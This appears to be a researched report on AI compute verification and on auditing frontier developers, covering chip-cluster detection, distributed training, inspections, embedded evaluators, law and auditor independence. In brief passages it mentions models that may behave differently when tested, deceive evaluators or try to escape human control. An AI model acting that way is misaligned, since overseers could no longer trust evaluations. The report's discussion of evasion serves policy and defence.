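Utilities have already found loads about the size of a 16-chip cluster's. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kW, according to Parshall. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the total on customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. A 16-chip cluster draws seven times that limit, so an auditor could set a higher one and expose fewer innocent customers.

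Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic and expect a 100 kW load to blend in among millions of medium-sized business customers. Parshall's data suggest that the load's steady power draw would reveal it if it had its own meter. If it shared a meter with a much larger customer, the readings alone probably wouldn't reveal it.

Parshall also assumes that the auditor can trust the grid data, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for a private company's chips in its own country. But a government hiding its own project could falsify the utility's records or avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 H100s.

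### Training spread over many small sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. With newer methods, several sites each train their own copy of the model for many steps before combining their results, so the connections between sites can be much slower. MIRI warns that monitoring only large data centres would encourage cheats to train this way, and recommends tracking the chips themselves instead.

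MIRI's researchers have disagreed about how much training undeclared chips could support. The group's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls it "somewhat impractical" to reach the prohibited training threshold (10²⁴ FLOP) with such chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training on many clusters, each too small to need registration, and found that together they could exceed every threshold that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed, though at a higher cost than a single data centre.

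Rahman's result is an extrapolation. The largest published run with the main method used 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. But researchers are improving these methods quickly, and Ansari thinks frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

Rahman considers chip tracking and whistleblowers among the best defences, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Spreading a run across sites wastes some of the computing, so the operator needs more chips, and more chips are then unaccounted for.

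Parshall calculates how many sites inspectors would have to visit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-chip clusters would need about 130 sites for two years, and about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough power to mask one. By the formula for random checks, about 5,400 visits would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster, or 2,700 a year. If the clusters were hidden at the sites that most favour the operator, inspectors would need more:

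| Size of the hidden run | Random visits a year for a 95% chance of detection within two years |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 800 |

The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large country could probably carry out enough inspections to find all but the smallest of these runs. The figures assume that inspectors never overlook a cluster at a site they visit. If they overlooked half of the clusters, they would need about twice as many visits.

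Parshall limits a run to two years because runs that started later would overtake a longer one. That limit assumes a treaty that slows progress, and at today's pace it would be about four and a half months. To finish in that time, an operator would need to use more sites at once, and each extra site would make a random visit more likely to find one.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

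More sites also mean more people who could expose the project. Parshall estimates that keeping 130 clusters running would occupy at least one or two technicians full-time, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. If each person who knew had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project each year, a project known to 100 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure within one year and 87 per cent within two. For a project known to ten people, the chances would be 10 and 18 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is only illustrative, and the real rate could be lower because a state would choose people it trusted.

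Whistleblowers can report a site of any size, and governments can start a programme for them without new technology. Wasil and colleagues suggest following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018, three people who had exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million, two years after the company agreed to a $415 million settlement.

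A reward is no use to someone who can't safely contact the auditor. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that an employee with something to report doesn't have to approach the auditor. Interviewers can also compare different people's accounts of the same work. Baker and colleagues caution that how well interviews work depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

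Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared computing without the other state's permission, through spies, intercepted messages and hacking. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills the information environment with disinformation and noise. Baker and colleagues note that third parties struggle to verify intelligence findings, partly because an agency may have to expose a source to prove its claim.

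Human sources can also raise false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied partly on a defector's account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which turned out not to exist. Inspectors would therefore need to check a tip about a hidden data centre by visiting the building, and an agreement would have to give them the right to enter it at short notice.

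## Who audits AI developers now, and what makes their findings credible?

The outsiders who examine frontier AI developers today are mostly researchers invited by the companies, and they mostly study models and safety practices, not hardware. No inspector can yet demand entry to a building on the suspicion that it holds undeclared AI chips.

These invitations became much broader in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company take in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

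### METR at Anthropic

The first embedded team came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what frontier models can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team does, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

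*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms for publishing METR's reports. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

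METR had much less freedom in its earlier work for Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to a possible veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster the company's models were improving, had a third set of terms.

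| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report alone | Could veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
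| Embedded evaluation, announced in October | Company laptops and internal tools | No veto; redactions only in set categories |

Anthropic made no redactions to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the November assessment. Broader redaction rights still applied to that assessment, probably because METR had begun it in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower ones.

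METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster, but they also prevented readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

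Access was still useful. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called an overall speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the public report could hardly have objected with the same authority.

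### Accenture and OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The announcement says no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

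In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Delays matter more in AI than in most industries because a developer may have replaced the model by the time the report appears.

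Companies had cooperated with outsiders on a smaller scale before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, so outside access doesn't have to involve extensive redaction.

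### Who sees the chip records?

An embedded evaluator can learn a lot about a company without learning how it uses its chips. During the November assessment, METR reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmark scores, headcount and staff use of AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, a conclusion it could hardly have reached from public information.

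METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, the check that most resembled compute accounting. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this kind of figure. It gives a snapshot from inside the company and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such measurements. Until an evaluator does so, the snapshot is a self-report. The October announcement lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to release, so evaluators might be able to check the figures but not publish them.

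METR is generally entitled to roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, so it would see the logs showing which chips ran which job only if that team sees them. At OpenAI, access to such logs would depend on the scope agreed with each assessor. The published terms on redaction and delay don't in themselves entitle anyone to chip records, and Accenture could carry out all its listed tasks without those records.

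Even an evaluator with the complete logs would have to check them. For example, METR couldn't tell from the hypothetical operator's logs alone whether the 1,000 chips listed as broken were broken.

### What the law requires

Most American state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish a safety plan but not to let anyone check it.

| Law | What the developer must publish or report | Who may or must check |
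|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | No annual independent audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties to those in California and New York | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
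| The EU's AI Act | Technical documentation for the regulator; serious incidents for models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest report can have consequences if someone discovers it. In New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

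Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits from 2026. The Illinois audits could become the first regular outside check that a frontier developer can't cancel, but they won't check much of the developers' computing unless auditors examine the underlying records as well as the written policies.

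EU law comes closest to requiring records of chip use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources used in training, including the number of operations and the training time, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. The office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the office investigate when it chooses, but they don't guarantee that anyone will examine a particular developer each year.

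The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers goes further on outside evaluation. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

Members of the US Congress have proposed three federal regimes, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

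### Money is only one kind of dependence

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture could therefore lose both a fee and a wider business relationship if its findings are unwelcome. Anthropic has a financial interest too, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety work.

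METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic doesn't pay it and it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute fund it. METR does accept free model access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to return. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this dependence makes Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors misleading, because METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges is right about the authority, but it doesn't follow that METR's work is worthless, since METR has publicly disagreed with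 Anthropic while depending on it for access. Such disagreement will be harder when a finding would delay a valuable product.

Personal ties are harder to remove in a field this small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges notes that accountants face much stricter rules, and would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

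Strict independence rules would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the audits. Anthropic lists expertise as a requirement alongside independence, including knowledge of how a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Auditing computing requires different expertise, including knowing why training might reach 50 per cent utilisation, what a checkpoint contains and how an operator could replay old power readings. Model evaluators may know little about these subjects, and accounting firms may know even less.

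There is also little auditing labour. METR's November team amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

### How sure is the auditor?

Financial auditors distinguish between reasonable assurance, which means they have enough evidence to say that the accounts are fairly stated, and limited assurance, which means only that they saw nothing to suggest the accounts were misstated. A reader who doesn't know which one applies can easily mistake a brief review for a thorough one.

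*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI developers. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception. Audits at higher levels need deeper access and rely less on the company's word. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage leads AVERI, which promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the idea. A common scale would still make it harder for any company to advertise a light review as a full audit.

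METR's recent work seems to fall near the lower end of this scale. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The November assessment went much deeper, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR worked from the company's records. Neither review was meant to catch an operator that had forged its data. An audit between rival states would need to, so it depends on the taps, sensors and repeated computations that embedded evaluators don't currently use.

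An auditor of chips can state its assurance as a number, along with the assumptions behind it. If it inspects 299 randomly chosen chips and finds no misuse, it could report 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the listed chips were misused, provided that the list is complete and its inspectors would recognise misuse. This is far more useful than "no concerns identified", and it lets critics see exactly which assumptions to challenge.

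Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies make few standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection applies less to claims about computing. A claim such as "these 12,000 chips trained this model for 87 days" is either true or false, even if it is difficult to find out which.

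### The auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to report what the factories wanted.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new system changed several things at once:

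- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings soon afterwards, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

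Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

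Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely pollution varies between plants), and the worst polluters cut the most. In 2015 the regulator drew on these results to reform its audit rules across the state.

The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because every treated plant received all of them. Repeat checks may have been essential. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and technicians repeat a random fifth of all readings, the chance that they repeat at least one of the ten is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A regulator that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

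In AI auditing, the trial's findings apply best to work that a second person can repeat. For example, one inspector can read the serial numbers of 59 chips, and another can recheck a random 12. Similarly, one computer can re-run a sample of a model's answers, and another can re-run a fifth of that sample. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model poses "low" risk, so repeating that judgement does not check it in the same way.

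There are also only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations that could examine them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a market of auditors who already knew how to measure smoke. Random assignment among four assessors would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but each assessor would soon know every developer and hope for work or jobs there. Repeat checks would expose the operator's secrets to a second team, unless both teams worked in a secure facility. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, while most evaluators of AI developers have no comparable authority behind them.

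### Private auditors, government inspectors or an international body

The clearest role for accredited private auditors is in export controls. Avellar and Grunewald would let them do inspections and record checks for BIS, the US export control agency. The auditors could also check whether exporters had properly investigated their customers before selling to them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as moderately effective and not invasive. For the accreditation system, they cite a separate proposal by Grunewald and Aarne, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*.

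The main reason to involve private firms is capacity. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to give BIS enough capacity. Private auditing could expand as the trade it monitors grows, and exporters could pay for it.

If exporters also chose the auditors, though, the system would work like the old one in Gujarat. It would be better for exporters to pay a levy to BIS, which would assign auditors at random and send its own inspectors to repeat some of the visits. BIS could withdraw accreditation from firms whose findings repeatedly failed these checks. Congress took a similar step in financial auditing in 2002, after Enron collapsed, by creating a board to inspect accounting firms.

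Government inspectors can demand records, question witnesses under threat of penalty and return without an invitation, powers that accreditation can't easily provide. They are most useful when a company refuses to cooperate or an auditor has found something serious. However, a government may also be the AI developer's customer or promote it abroad, so public funding doesn't guarantee independence. Governments that can't match the companies' salaries will also struggle to hire experts, and some already rely on outside help. For example, METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

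Neither kind of auditor would satisfy a rival state. China wouldn't accept a certificate from an American firm accredited by an American agency, and the United States wouldn't accept the Chinese equivalent. Under a treaty, each side could send its own inspectors, or both could rely on an international body like the IAEA. National inspectors have a strong incentive to find violations, and perhaps to report false ones. An international body has less reason to favour either side, but it depends on its members for money, staff and permission to enter sites. A mixed team of inspectors from both sides and a third party makes sense, because a finding that all three accept would be difficult to dismiss as partisan. The design with sealed facilities uses separate computers for each side and a third party for the same reason.

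These arrangements suit different jobs. Accredited firms, backed by government inspectors, could do routine checks on exporters and domestic developers, while a treaty would need people whom both governments had agreed to admit. An export audit could test some of the methods before a treaty is in place. Avellar and Grunewald expect that experience with chip exports would help in monitoring later international agreements.

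### When a finding is ambiguous

A failed check doesn't show what caused it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a hash that doesn't match its record, which could result from cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or a bug in the auditor's software. If the operator can always blame a fault, the risk of detection no longer deters it from cheating. But if the auditor treats every fault as a violation, honest operators will soon leave the agreement.

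Counting failures helps with the most common faults. If one in 10,000 honest re-runs fails and the auditor makes 3,000 checks a day, an honest operator should have about nine failures in 30 days, and 20 or more in only about one month in a thousand. An operator who secretly swapped one answer in 1,000 would have about 99, if every swap failed the check. An operator who swapped one in 10,000 would have only about 18, and would reach 20 in about one month in three. Over six months, the expected totals would be about 54 for the honest operator and 108 for the one swapping one answer in 10,000, which are easy to tell apart.

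This works only if the auditor measured the usual failure rate while it could be sure that the operator was honest, and if failures are independent. A single faulty chip could produce 50 in an afternoon. The auditor then needs to find the cause by the agreed procedure, in which, according to the overview, each step should disclose more until the two sides can decide between error and malice. A workable sequence might be:

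1. The auditor repeats the check on a different computer. If the failure disappears, it records a fault in its own equipment.
2. The operator gets a fixed time, perhaps three days, to supply the maintenance log and the surrounding records.
3. The auditor compares the explanation with evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as a power sensor or a network tap, and takes a larger sample from the same chips and hours.
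4. Inspectors visit at short notice, remove the suspect chip and test it.
5. If the cause is still unclear, the auditor reports the finding as unresolved, with the evidence for each explanation, and a separate body decides what to do.

Most faults should be resolved at the first or second step, before anyone has seen secret information or made an accusation. Deadlines matter because delay gives an operator time to invent a better story. Refusal to cooperate needs its own rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define it as a procedural violation, so the auditor wouldn't have to prove what the operator was hiding. Repeated faults of the same kind should also count against the operator, even if each has an innocent explanation, because the operator could have fixed the cause.

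The separation of reporting from judgment in the last step comes from nuclear safeguards, where IAEA inspectors report what they found and the agency's Board of Governors judges whether a state has complied. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples suggested several operations. The agency asked for explanations, found them inadequate, and in February 1993 requested access to two sites that might hold the missing waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, although the inspectors still didn't know how much plutonium it had made.
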